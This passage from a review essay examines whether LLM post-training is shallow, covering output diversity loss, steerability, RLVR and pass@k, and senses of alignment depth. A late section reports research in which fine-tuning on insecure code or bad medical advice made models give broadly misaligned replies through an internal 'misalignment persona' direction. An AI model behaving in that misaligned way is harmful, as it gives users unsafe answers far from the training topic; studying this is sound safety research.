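On GSM8K, the distance over all outputs fell from 0.172 in the base model to 0.051 in the final Think model. Over correct outputs it fell from 0.135 to 0.050, so most of the loss persisted among correct outputs. Karouzos and colleagues estimate that the share of the loss that persists among correct outputs is 83% for instruction following, 57% to 64% for maths, 38% for MBPP and less than 10% for HumanEval. The scores in their tables give higher shares for the final Think model alone, about 70% on GSM8K and 65% on MBPP, probably because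 the summary figures combine several models. The HumanEval share is the least reliable, because the base model solved so few of those problems that there were hardly any correct outputs to compare.

The narrowing among right answers is small in absolute terms, since even the base model's correct GSM8K answers had a Vendi score of only 1.7. But it has a practical cost. If a developer samples sixteen answers and takes the most common one, the base model's accuracy on GSM8K rises by 24 points and the Think model's by 0.4. Most of that difference comes from the Think model being nearly always right already, but the pattern also holds at equal accuracy. On algebra problems, an RL-Zero model and the Think model without its reasoning text both solved about 49% at the first attempt, and voting added 15 points for the first and 7 for the second. (Pass@k, which asks whether any sampled answer is right,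 belongs with the question of whether post-training adds new ability.)

Stories can't be filtered by correctness, so it is harder to judge whether better quality makes up for the lost variety. A language model judge preferred the Think and Instruct stories to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons, even though both lineages had lost about 63% of the variety. Most readers would probably prefer one good story to six poor ones, but someone using a model to brainstorm might not.

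### Changed probabilities over an unchanged model

A defender of the shallow view can accept all these measurements but deny that they show deep change. Suppose a base model sets its stories in a village, a city, at sea or in a desert with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and post-training adds 3 to the logit for "village". The probabilities become about 93%, 3%, 2% and 1%. If the four kinds of story are unrelated, the Vendi score of a large sample falls from 3.6 to 1.4, but the model still knows as much about deserts as before. On this view, a user who asks for a desert story should get one as good as the base model's, and a change in prompting or sampling should bring the variety back.

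Karouzos and colleagues tested one such change. They started each reply with an empty reasoning block, which made the Think models answer directly, because the habit of reasoning in writing might itself have made the answers more alike. They report that this recovered no variety. Their data clearly support this on twelve of the fifteen tasks, where the average distance was 0.118 both with and without the reasoning, but the results were different on the three summarization tasks.

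| Summarization task | Variety, base | Variety, Think | Variety, Think without reasoning | Judge prefers Think to the reference summary | Same, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR (Reddit posts) | 0.353 | 0.161 | 0.323 | 38% | 13% |
| CNN/DailyMail (news) | 0.279 | 0.091 | 0.220 | 98% | 50% |
| XSum (one-sentence news) | 0.451 | 0.092 | 0.167 | 96% | 74% |

Variety came back almost fully on the Reddit posts and partly on the news, but the summaries got much worse, so the extra variety may be mostly errors. The test is good evidence that the written reasoning does not cause the collapse and that the cause lies in the weights. It is weaker evidence about depth, because the weights also determine the logit for "village".

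Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) tried more direct remedies in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*. They asked base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, for stories beginning "Once upon a time". Another model labelled each story's location, genre, main character and five other attributes, and the researchers computed the entropy of these labels, which is higher when they are more varied. Larger base models wrote more varied stories, while larger instruction-tuned models mostly wrote less varied ones, so the gap in variety between the two types grew with size.

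They then had the instruction-tuned models brainstorm ideas before writing, or write several stories in one reply with an instruction to make them differ. Both methods narrowed the gap, the second one more, but neither closed it. This is evidence against the view that the variety is intact and a better prompt would recover it, though it doesn't prove that no prompt would work. In separate tests on smaller models that they had trained themselves, raising the sampling temperature reduced quality and beyond some point stopped adding variety. That result is less informative because raising the temperature flattens the probabilities for every token. A temperature that makes desert settings more likely also makes bad grammar more likely, so it would be a poor fix even if post-training had changed only the choice of story setting.

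### One long answer in place of several short ones

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) make the best case for the shallow reading in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*. They argue that an aligned model keeps the base model's useful variety but gathers it into single answers. They compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base and chat models on 434 controversial yes-or-no questions and 50 open-ended ones, sampling five answers to each. The chat model's answers shared many more words with each other and were much longer, averaging 412 words on the controversial questions compared with 37 for the base model. Most of the base model's answers said either yes or no, while the chat model's usually presented both sides.

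If a base model answers a disputed question with three short yeses and two short noes, while all five chat answers set out the case for each side, any measure that compares samples will find more variety in the base model. But a user who reads only one answer learns more from the chat model. Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model left out useful material. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of it the chat answer covered. The base answers with the most material missing from the chat answers tended to be unhelpful.

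They then tried to reproduce the chat model's answers by prompting the base model. The prompt that came closest contained three example questions with the chat model's replies, plus a summary of its reply to the current question. They measured similarity as the share of word stems two answers have in common. On the open-ended questions, the best of five base samples scored 0.33 against a chat reply, while two chat replies scored 0.34 against each other on average. On the controversial questions, the scores were 0.31 and 0.36.

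This shows that the base model could write answers much like the chat model's without any change to its weights, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. But the summary in the prompt came from the answer the base model was to imitate, so the prompt supplied the content, and choosing the content is a large part of what the chat model does. The comparison is also generous because it sets the best of five samples against an average. Lake and colleagues note that they tested only English question answering, on models of up to 7 billion parameters.

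Their argument doesn't extend to story writing, because a single answer can present both sides of a dispute but a single story can't replace several different ones. The loss of variety in stories, which both Karouzos and colleagues and Springer and colleagues found, therefore needs some other explanation. On contested questions, the two accounts may both be partly right. In the Olmo 3 tests, the embedding distance between answers to one set of such questions fell by 78% in the Think lineage. But the Think model's score on a separate test of whether answers contradict each other barely fell, from 1.09 to 1.04, where anything above 1 means that contradictions outweigh agreement. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether the model really took different sides or was just inconsistent.

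### When the model can no longer take the other side

If post-training only makes some answers rarer, a model should still be able to give the rare ones when a user asks for them. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) calls this ability in-context steerability and tests whether it survives post-training.

They begin with the standard idealised form of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which training maximises reward but pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible model is then

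$$\pi^\star(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x, y)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability of reply $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the reward, and a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty. Suppose two opposing answers start out equally likely and one earns 0.1 more reward. With $\beta = 10$ the favoured answer gets 73% of the probability, and with $\beta = 50$ it gets more than 99%. A slight majority preference among the people who rate answers can thus become near-unanimity in the model. The formula also expresses the shallow reading about as purely as possible, because it only reweights replies that the starting model could already give. But it describes each prompt separately. It doesn't describe how a real network, trained on some prompts, will behave on others.

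Dierking and colleagues used questions about everyday decisions, each offering two actions that express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model toward one side, with a separate run for each side of six value dimensions. The models soon chose mostly the trained side. With supervised fine-tuning, they chose it on nearly all new questions after a small part of the first pass through the data.

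The researchers also told the models which value to follow, and counted a question as steerable only if the model gave the matching answer for each of the two values. The models began highly steerable and became less so during training, including on questions about work and family, which the training data did not cover. This decline occurred with supervised fine-tuning, preference optimization and reinforcement learning. When the models wrote answers in their own words, steerability fell later, and some versions that no longer picked the opposing option could still argue for it. That ability also declined with more training.

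Training a model to prefer one answer also made it worse at following an instruction to give the other, which counts against a separable change. To see why, Dierking and colleagues asked the models to identify which of the two actions expressed a described value. Recognition declined along with steerability, and the models also failed at recognition on most of the questions where steering failed. They conclude that the models failed mainly because they could not tell which answer was wanted, and less because they refused to give it.

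The recognition failure may be shallow, with a trained habit overriding knowledge the model still had. In the final Llama model, recognition was near zero under the same strict rule, which requires a right answer for both values. A model that had forgotten what collectivism means would guess, and independent guesses would satisfy the rule about a quarter of the time. A score near zero suggests that the model picked the trained option whatever the question was.

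The next experiment fits that explanation. The researchers briefly fine-tuned the final Llama models on correctly answered recognition questions. Recognition and steerability both rose from near zero to over 90% on new questions, and the models largely kept their trained preference. Because both abilities returned after a few updates, they were probably not erased. Dierking and colleagues caution that the recognition and steering prompts had similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between two nearly identical tasks. They also say that the set-up, which uses a single one-sided signal, is not meant to describe deployed models, whose training mixes many objectives.

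So the default preference and the steerability were partly separable, but separating them took further training. Their other remedy also works during training, by adding a penalty when the mix of views across the model's answers drifts from a mix the developer has chosen. They prove that in the idealised case this changes only how often each view appears, not the relative probabilities of replies within each view. So far they have tried it in two settings.

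None of these studies examined the internals of the models. The direct test would be to check whether a probe like Laubrock's can still distinguish the collectivist action from the individualist one in the collapsed model. If it could, the loss would lie in the readout. I would guess that it could, given how quickly the skill came back.

### Variety follows the training data

How much variety a model loses depends heavily on its post-training data. Springer and colleagues found that models that fit this data more closely produced less varied outputs, and that adding more post-training examples reduced variety further. Larger models fit the data more closely, which would explain why they lose more variety. These findings are correlations, but the researchers also ran a controlled experiment. They built training sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories each, limited to 5, 14 or 48 topics. After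 ordinary fine-tuning, a 2.5-billion-parameter model produced more varied topics when its training set had more varied topics. The same happened when they varied the number of personas.

Their explanation is that fine-tuning data teaches two things at once, how to write a good answer given a topic and which topics to choose. Developers usually want the first and get the second with it. The remedy, annotation-anchored training, keeps them apart with short tags that another model writes to describe each text's topic, setting and characters:

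1. During pretraining, the tags come before each chunk of text, so the model learns to predict a wide range of tags and then to write text that fits them.
2. During fine-tuning, the tags come between the prompt and the answer, but the model gets no training signal from almost all of them. It learns to write better answers without learning the narrower choice of topics.
3. When a user sends a prompt, the model writes tags first and then an answer to match.

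The table gives the entropy of the story labels for models that Springer and colleagues pretrained themselves.

| Model | 0.6B | 1B | 2.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, ordinary pretraining | 8.24 | 8.47 | 8.56 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 6.86 | 6.64 | 6.88 |
| Annotation-anchored | 7.87 | 7.67 | 8.30 |
| Annotation-anchored, no tags when answering | 6.26 | 6.48 | 7.01 |

The researchers highlight that the method closed about 85% of the gap between the base and fine-tuned models at 2.5 billion parameters. By the same calculation, it closed 73% at 0.6 billion and 56% at 1 billion, so the benefit does not grow steadily with size. Average accuracy on nine standard tests stayed within about 1.5 points of ordinary fine-tuning. These are small models, and nobody has yet shown the method on a large one.

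The last two rows of the table use the same weights, but without the tags (last row) the stories are about as uniform as after ordinary fine-tuning. This bears directly on the shallow reading, because it shows that a model can keep the ability to write varied stories when its usual answers have lost their variety. Fewer distinct outputs are therefore weak evidence of lost ability.

Springer and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to a 1-billion-parameter model that had never seen tags in pretraining. The entropy was 7.06, closer to that of ordinary fine-tuning than to that of the full method, which includes tags in pretraining. This weakens the case for separability, because developers could adjust the manner of the answers without narrowing their content only after building a division between the two into pretraining. Ordinary base models have no such division.

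The Olmo 3 lineages support the same conclusion. Two-teacher data removed most of the variety in one step, broader data restored some of it, and among the RL-Zero models the loss depended on the reward. A reward for following instructions kept 99% of the base variety on average, and a reward for passing code tests kept 88%. A general claim that post-training is shallow or deep therefore groups together several quite different changes. These differences also matter for transfer, because a weight delta from a narrow dataset could reduce a new base model's variety while improving its scores. The Llama transfer experiments measured accuracy but not variety, so they could not have detected this.

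## Whether gains in reasoning add new ability

Some of the largest gains from post-training are in maths and code, which makes reasoning a hard test of the shallow view that a base model can already do everything its post-trained version can. Some researchers accordingly argue that training elicits ability by making the model more likely to write solutions that its base model already wrote occasionally. Others argue that training can create ability, giving the model solutions its base model lacked. Loss of variety after training complicates the comparison, because a model that nearly always takes the same approach has fewer chances of reaching an answer by an unusual route.

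### Training on checkable answers, and pass@k

Most of the dispute concerns reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the method that Ma and colleagues used in their calibration experiments. One training step goes roughly as follows:

1. The model writes several attempts at a problem, for example eight.
2. A program gives each attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is right, or if the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise.
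3. The training algorithm scores each attempt against its group. In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the score is the reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.
4. The weights change so that attempts with positive scores become more likely and attempts with negative scores become less likely.

If one of the eight attempts is right, it scores about +2.65 and each wrong one scores about −0.38. If all eight are wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. So the method in its plain form can only reinforce solutions that the model already produces during training.

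To find out what a model can produce at all, researchers use pass@k, the share of problems that at least one of $k$ sampled answers solves. Ordinary accuracy is pass@1. If a model solves problem $x$ with probability $p_x$ on each attempt, then, as in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026),

$$\text{pass@}k(x) = 1 - (1 - p_x)^k.$$

Suppose a test has two problems. The base model solves the easy one in 20% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. After training, the model solves the easy one in 90% of attempts and the hard one in 0.1%.

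| Attempts per problem | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11% | 45% |
| 4 | 33% | 50% |
| 16 | 62% | 51% |
| 256 | 99.7% | 61% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it somewhere between 4 and 16 attempts. Pass@k measures whether a model can reach a correct answer within k attempts, not how useful the model is. Most users would still prefer the trained model, because they would not know which of 256 answers to trust if they had no way to check them.

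### Base models that catch up

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides the best-known evidence for elicitation. It compares models before and after RLVR on maths, code and questions about images. The maths experiments used pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models that other teams had trained by RLVR without supervised fine-tuning first, so the comparison is with a base model. The code and image experiments started from instruction-tuned models.

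The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models caught up as $k$ reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of hard maths and science questions, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version at $k = 128$. On AIME 2024, two models with stronger training started nearly 30 points ahead of their base models but fell behind at larger $k$.

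Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and tracked its performance during training. The table gives its scores on 821 new problems from the same source and on MATH500, an easier set.

| Training steps | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 | MATH500, pass@1 | MATH500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
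| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

After 150 steps, accuracy on a single attempt had more than doubled, while reach had hardly changed. After 450 steps, the model solved about 43 fewer of the 821 problems in 256 attempts than its base did. Yue and colleagues' results with six training algorithms look more like a tie between base and trained models, although they write that base models consistently overtake trained ones. On the new problems, the six trained models scored between 67.0 and 69.7 at $k = 256$, compared with 69.1 for the base model, and on MATH500 all six scored slightly higher than the base. A tie still supports elicitation, since a model that had learned to solve problems its base could not should have scored higher.

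Yue and colleagues also list which problems each model solved. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, the base model solved 23, and the trained model solved 19 of those and no others. In a sample of coding problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, one of which was new. This partly fits the shallow view, because the starting models could already solve all but one of the problems that the trained models solved. But in each set, the trained model failed to solve four of the 23 problems that the starting model had solved, so training did not leave the original abilities unchanged.

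### Why a gain at one attempt can cost reach

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* shows mathematically how this trade-off can arise. It treats training as changing how often the model uses each of several strategies shared by many problems. Once the strategies specialise, every change that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on some problem. For example, a model might learn that setting up equations works on most problems and begin almost every answer that way. Its average success rate would rise, but it would now fail problems that need a list of cases.

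*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that the loss of ability occurs on problems that the base model solves unreliably, where repeated attempts would have found an answer. Training commits the model to one approach on these problems before it has learned which approach works. There is little ability to lose on problems that the base model never solves.

Loss of variety does not explain the whole decline. Yue and colleagues raised the sampling temperature of a trained model until its outputs were as unpredictable as the base model's. Its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

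### Lucky guesses and unsurprising text

A model can reach the right answer by accident, and large values of $k$ give it many chances. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would be right about once in a thousand attempts. Given 256 attempts per problem, it would get 23% of the problems right at least once, and 64% given 1,024, the number Yue and colleagues drew for AIME. A base model whose wrong answers vary more also covers more of the possible answers.

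Yue and colleagues checked whether the base model was reaching right answers by luck. They removed the AIME problems that it could sometimes answer without any reasoning, which left 18, and the pattern was similar. They then read the reasoning behind the right answers to the hardest problems that remained. Leaving out one ambiguous case, at least one line of reasoning was valid for five of six problems with the base model and four of six with the trained one. On GSM8K the counts were 24 of 25 and 23 of 25. These samples are small, but the base model doesn't seem to have benefited much from luck. The base model's advantage at large $k$ also appeared in code, where guessing is close to impossible because a program has to pass every test.

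Another part of the argument is weaker. Yue and colleagues claim that the trained model's lines of reasoning were already among those the base model could write. They tested this with perplexity, which measures how surprising a text is to a model on average. If $q_t$ is the probability that the model gives to token number $t$ after reading the prompt and the earlier tokens, the perplexity of a text of $T$ tokens is

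$$\text{PPL} = (q_1\, q_2 \cdots q_T)^{-1/T}.$$

On two AIME problems, with 16 replies from each model, the trained model's replies had low perplexity under the base model. But perplexity averages over the whole reply, so it can be low even when the base model gives a few decisive tokens very low probability. If the base model gives 990 tokens of a 1,000-token reply a probability of 90% and the other ten a probability of 1%, the reply's perplexity is 1.16, compared with 1.11 if every token had 90%. Yet the base model would choose all ten unlikely tokens only once in $10^{20}$ attempts.

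The same study also contains a clear case of supervised fine-tuning adding ability. DeepSeek's distilled 7-billion-parameter model, trained on reasoning written by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, had a pass@k curve well above that of its base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, throughout. So even on evidence from the most cited defenders of elicitation, the claim that post-training only draws out existing ability holds for reinforcement learning but fails for supervised fine-tuning.

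### Twenty-nine problems that training fixed

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for elicitation in individual problems and in internal features. They found 29 GSM8K problems that the base model Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got wrong when it always chose its most probable next token, but got right after reinforcement learning. They then sampled the base model 64 times on each problem.

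| Attempts | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 29 that the base model solved | 23.5% | 60% | 78% | 91% | 97% | 100% |

The base model solved all 29 problems within 64 attempts, so training had made existing successes more reliable. However, these problems were not far beyond the base model's ability, since it solved almost a quarter of them on the first try. With only 29 problems, the true share that the base model would fail to solve in 64 attempts could also be as high as about 10%.

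The researchers also tracked features in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already been instruction-tuned. They trained one sparse autoencoder on activations from the starting model and every saved checkpoint together, so that each feature kept its meaning throughout training. The changes were small, gradual and largest near the last layer. Features that responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and formula delimiters grew stronger, while features for the people and units in a problem grew weaker. However, the autoencoder left about half of the variation in the activations unexplained, so it could have missed large changes.

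Most of the early gain came from answer format. Du and colleagues scored each reply strictly, requiring the answer inside the expected markers, and leniently, accepting it anywhere. In one example, the model correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but failed the strict test because it left out the markers. The researchers then added the strengthened features to the starting model's activations at layer 27 of 28, without training it.

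| | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Replies with the right markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Starting model with features added | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After short reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Du and colleagues put the share of the gain recovered this way at around 80%, though on these figures the altered model slightly beat the trained one. This is about as strong as support for the shallow view could be, at least for a small model after a short run. A prompt with worked examples similarly raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the trained model's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, however, the worked examples fell well short of training, raising the score from 36.0% to 45.2%, while training raised it to 61.4%.

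Du and colleagues restarted training and continued for 2,000 steps with a constant learning rate. Lenient accuracy, which ignores format, rose from 0.300 to 0.408, which they call a modest gain in actual reasoning. The scores are consistent with a test of 120 problems, on which right answers would have risen from 36 to 49, so chance could account for part of the gain. The starting model's lenient accuracy was 0.275 in the steering experiment, which gives some idea of the noise.

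They also found a small group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Removing these features lowered its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a similar group of formatting features changed the score by less than a point. But holding the arithmetic features at a high level in the base model raised its score by only 6 points, compared with about 34 from training. The trained model kept these features active throughout its reply, whereas in the base model they faded. Training therefore added sustained computation using features the base model already had, and this computation did not behave like the detachable component that Zbeeb and colleagues inferred from their reasoning vector.

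### A puzzle family that went from 0% to 100%

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a test for which the starting model should have no existing ability for post-training to elicit. It uses Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape each robot carries. They turned the game into a small programming language with syntax they invented, so it could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. A program can remove a colour from the front of the tape and choose the next step based on that colour, or add a colour to the end. In the HAS family of puzzles, the program must accept exactly those robots whose tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

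The starting model, a 4-billion-parameter instruction-tuned Qwen3, solved none of these puzzles in 128 attempts each. Ordinary GRPO failed too, because every attempt earned zero. Sun and colleagues got past this in two stages:

1. For about 100 steps, they rewarded each program for the share of test cases it passed. The share of fully correct programs stayed below 1%, but the model began to produce a few.
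2. They then switched to a reward for passing every test. For roughly 450 more steps little seemed to happen, and then the success rate jumped to nearly 100%.

Researchers use the term "grokking" for a sudden jump like this after a long plateau. The trained model solved all 100 held-out puzzles of the family. The number of correct attempts helps explain the plateau. Each step used 768 attempts, so even a 0.5% success rate would give the algorithm about four correct programs to reinforce, whereas before the first stage there were almost none.

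This counts against the strong claim that reinforcement learning can't take a model beyond what it could already do. A defender of elicitation could answer that the starting model already had the parts, because it could read the syntax from the prompt and had learned in pretraining how to search for patterns. That is probably true, but a model can be capable of every step and still almost never produce the whole solution, even when asked repeatedly. Suppose a solution needs three unusual steps and the model takes each with a probability of 1%. It will then produce a complete solution about once in a million attempts. If partial credit raises the probability of each step to 90%, the success rate becomes 73%.

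The new skill had limits, and the success rate stayed at zero on a harder family from the same game, even with partial credit. Practicing first on related puzzles helped only when they shared the right structure. Pattern-matching puzzles led to near-complete success on HAS, but equally difficult numerical-comparison puzzles did not.

In another experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the model to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. It could then combine skills it had learned separately, with success rates of 60% to 70% on combinations where it had scored near zero. But it still failed almost completely on new kinds of motion, such as paths that repeat exactly because of special starting conditions.

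*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can move the boundary of a model's reasoning ability, here through the order in which problems appear. It identifies the same obstacle, that the problems most in need of new reasoning give the model no reward to learn from.

### Borrowing one token in twenty-five

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on maths problems and compared the trained model with the base model on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They had the base model write the answers while the trained model ran on the same text. When the two models' top choices for the next token differed, they used the trained model's choice. Otherwise, the base model sampled the token. This replaced about 4% of tokens.

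| Condition | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Base model, made to begin with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Same opening, with the base model's own top token wherever the two differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| The trained model's token wherever the two differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Borrowing one token in twenty-five recovered 90.5% of the gain in pass@1. The word "Alright", which the trained model habitually opens with, recovered 35% by itself. That part of the gain needs no new ability, and it resembles the shift in opening words that Lin and colleagues found in chat models.

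The experiment does not show that training made only a small change inside the model. The trained model's whole network ran at every step, over all the text so far, to produce each choice. The 4% counts only the places where its top choice differed from the base model's. If the base model gives the next token "So" a probability of 51% and the trained model gives it 95%, the token counts as agreement, although the two probabilities are quite different. A small internal change could also flip a close choice. The number of differing tokens can therefore understate or overstate the size of the internal change.

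Each token taken from the trained model also becomes part of the text that the base model continues. The mixed replies averaged 6,217 tokens, close to the trained model's 6,504 and almost twice the base model's 3,248. In one successful reply, the trained model supplied the word "Wait" just after a sum, and the base model then checked for double counting. At 4% of 6,217 tokens, a typical reply contains about 250 tokens from the trained model, and any of them can change the rest of the solution.

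Simple rules could not replace the trained model's choices about where to intervene. When Zhang and colleagues forced the base model to write "Wait" at places that tended to precede the trained model's pauses, accuracy fell from 10.0% to 4.5%. In a sample of successful replies, about three quarters of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and only 2.6% involved conspicuous words such as "Wait". One plausible reading is that the base model can check its work and training made it better at choosing when to do so. Zhang and colleagues say that testing this would require keeping only the replacements that prompt a check and comparing them with a rule that intervenes equally often.

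They also tested whether training only sharpens the base model's preferences. Power sampling, which needs no training, draws from the base model's distribution raised to the fourth power, favouring replies that already have high probability. It recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, but gave no consistent gain on AIME. The simplest version of elicitation therefore fails, because a base model's own probabilities do not identify its best answers, and the reward supplies that information. Training could still work by raising the probability of the base model's correct solutions in particular.

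The results at large $k$ repeat the pattern that Yue and colleagues reported. By 256 attempts, the trained model had lost its lead over its base, solving 61.4% of problems compared with the base model's 61.6%. The mixture solved 67.5%, a statistically significant lead over the trained model but not quite over the base model. Zhang and colleagues stress that this does not establish that training created new lines of reasoning, since the mixture is neither model and 256 attempts do not exhaust what the base model can write. But the trained model's token choices were more useful than its own pass@256 suggested, so pass@k of the trained model alone can understate what training contributed.

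### What would settle a given case

Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, argue that the type of training is not enough to tell whether a model gained new ability. Supervised fine-tuning can add ability if its examples come from a stronger source, and reinforcement learning can just make existing behaviour more frequent. They propose asking whether training changed the model's accessible support, the set of behaviours it can practically produce within a stated budget of sampling and search. The budget matters because a language model gives almost every sequence of tokens some tiny probability, so without a budget hardly any behaviour would count as new.

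Within that set, even a large improvement can be elicitation. Li and Liu use the same formula as Dierking and colleagues, in which training multiplies the probability of each reply by a factor that grows with its reward. If a correct solution starts at 2% and the factor is $e^5$, or about 148, its probability rises to about 75% after the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The same factor raises a solution that starts at one in a billion to only about one in seven million.

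Li and Liu distinguish four situations. In the first, a behaviour is already common, and in the second it is rare but appears with repeated sampling. Training elicits it in both cases. In the third, the behaviour lies behind a barrier, where success needs a chain of unlikely steps that ordinary sampling rarely completes, so training has to change how the model generates attempts. In the fourth, it is out of reach until the model gets new information, tools or more pretraining. The table applies this scheme to the cases above. The last column is an interpretation, since Li and Liu did not classify these experiments.

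| Case | Starting model with many attempts | Most plausible reading |
|---|---|---|
| 29 GSM8K problems, Du and colleagues | Solved all 29 within 64 | Elicitation of rare successes |
| Competition maths after short RLVR, Yue and colleagues | Solved about as many as the trained models within 256 | Elicitation, with some loss after longer training |
| Distillation from DeepSeek-R1, Yue and colleagues | Solved fewer than the distilled model | New ability, from a stronger teacher |
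| HAS puzzles, Sun and colleagues | Solved none in 128 | A barrier that partial credit helped the model cross |
| AIME with borrowed tokens, Zhang and colleagues | Solved 61.6% in 256, compared with 67.5% for the mixture | Undecided |

To show convincingly that training added a new ability, researchers would need to show that the base model fails under a generous budget, with as many attempts as the trained model and with worked examples in its prompt so that format is not the obstacle. The answers should be hard to guess, and researchers should report results for each problem. Li and Liu add a useful control, supervised fine-tuning on successful answers selected by a checker. If those answers came from the base model's own attempts and the control matched reinforcement learning, the gain would have come from selecting good answers that the base model could already write.

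Even then, a model that fails every attempt may still be able to solve the problem. After 128 straight failures, its true success rate could be as high as 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 straight failures. The HAS result is stronger evidence because the failures cover a whole family of puzzles. If the model made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles, its average success rate was probably below 0.03%.

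These experiments also tested mostly mathematics, using open models with roughly 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, most of them from the Qwen family. Larger models may have more latent ability to elicit, or they may explore well enough during training to find solutions that smaller models miss, and these experiments can't distinguish the two. Pass@k also requires a way to check answers. Equations and programs can be checked, but there is no obvious equivalent for much of what post-training changes, such as tone, honesty or when to refuse.

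## What "deep" alignment can mean and what transfer can show about it

People who call post-training "shallow" often mean different things. In this debate, the claim that post-training is shallow concerns format, style and the readout. Other researchers call a change shallow if it affects only the opening of an answer, if it takes few numbers to write down, or if later training easily reverses it. Evidence for one of these properties is often weak evidence for the others, so it helps to separate five senses of depth.

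| Sense of depth | A change is deep in this sense if | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|---|
| Position in the network | it alters early or middle layers, and not only the last few | Swap layers or activations between models |
| Reach into the answer | it still affects token probabilities late in a reply | Compare two models' probabilities at each token position |
| Information | no short description can reproduce it | Look for the shortest program that reaches a given score |
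| Durability | later training on other data does not easily reverse it | Keep training and watch how fast the behaviour fades |
| Breadth | it affects behaviour far from the training examples | Test the model on unrelated prompts |

### A small change with wide effects

A change can be shallow in one of these senses and deep in another. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained Qwen2.5-32B on the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had used. They used either full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, or low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which can change each weight matrix only by adding the product of two thin matrices. For a 5,000 by 5,000 matrix, full fine-tuning sets 25 million numbers, while LoRA sets 10,000 at rank 1 and 320,000 at rank 32.

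Drake and Eberstadt then asked the models the eight questions, unrelated to code, that Betley and colleagues had used. After low-rank training, 3.4% of the replies were coherent and misaligned, compared with 0.3% after full fine-tuning on the same data. So the low-rank change, which took less information to write down, had the wider effect.

Their explanation is that Qwen2.5 already has an internal direction for misaligned behaviour. When training can adjust only a few numbers, the easiest way to reduce its error is to strengthen that direction, which affects replies on every subject. Full fine-tuning can adjust enough numbers to learn only the coding habit. To test whether the direction causes the behaviour, they added it to a model that shared only its pretraining with the model the direction came from. About 2.8% of that model's replies were misaligned, compared with about 1.1% when they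 added random directions of the same length.

The rates are low, all the models come from one family, and some of the results come from single runs. Breadth also depends on the data, since full fine-tuning on bad medical advice did cause broad misalignment, in about 22% of replies. Still, the example shows that a small change can have broad effects.

### The length of the shortest program

The information sense has the most precise definition. Vergara-Browne and colleagues define the complexity of a task as the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score on it. If the program can also use a model's weights $\theta$ for free, the definition becomes

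$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\},$$

where $T$ is the task, $\delta$ the target score and $P_\theta$ a program with access to the weights. A program that solved 90% of grade-school maths problems without a model would presumably be enormous, since it would have to understand English. With a pretrained model, the program may only need to load the model and give it a good prompt. On this definition, the superficial alignment hypothesis says that many useful tasks that are complex by themselves become simple given a pretrained model.

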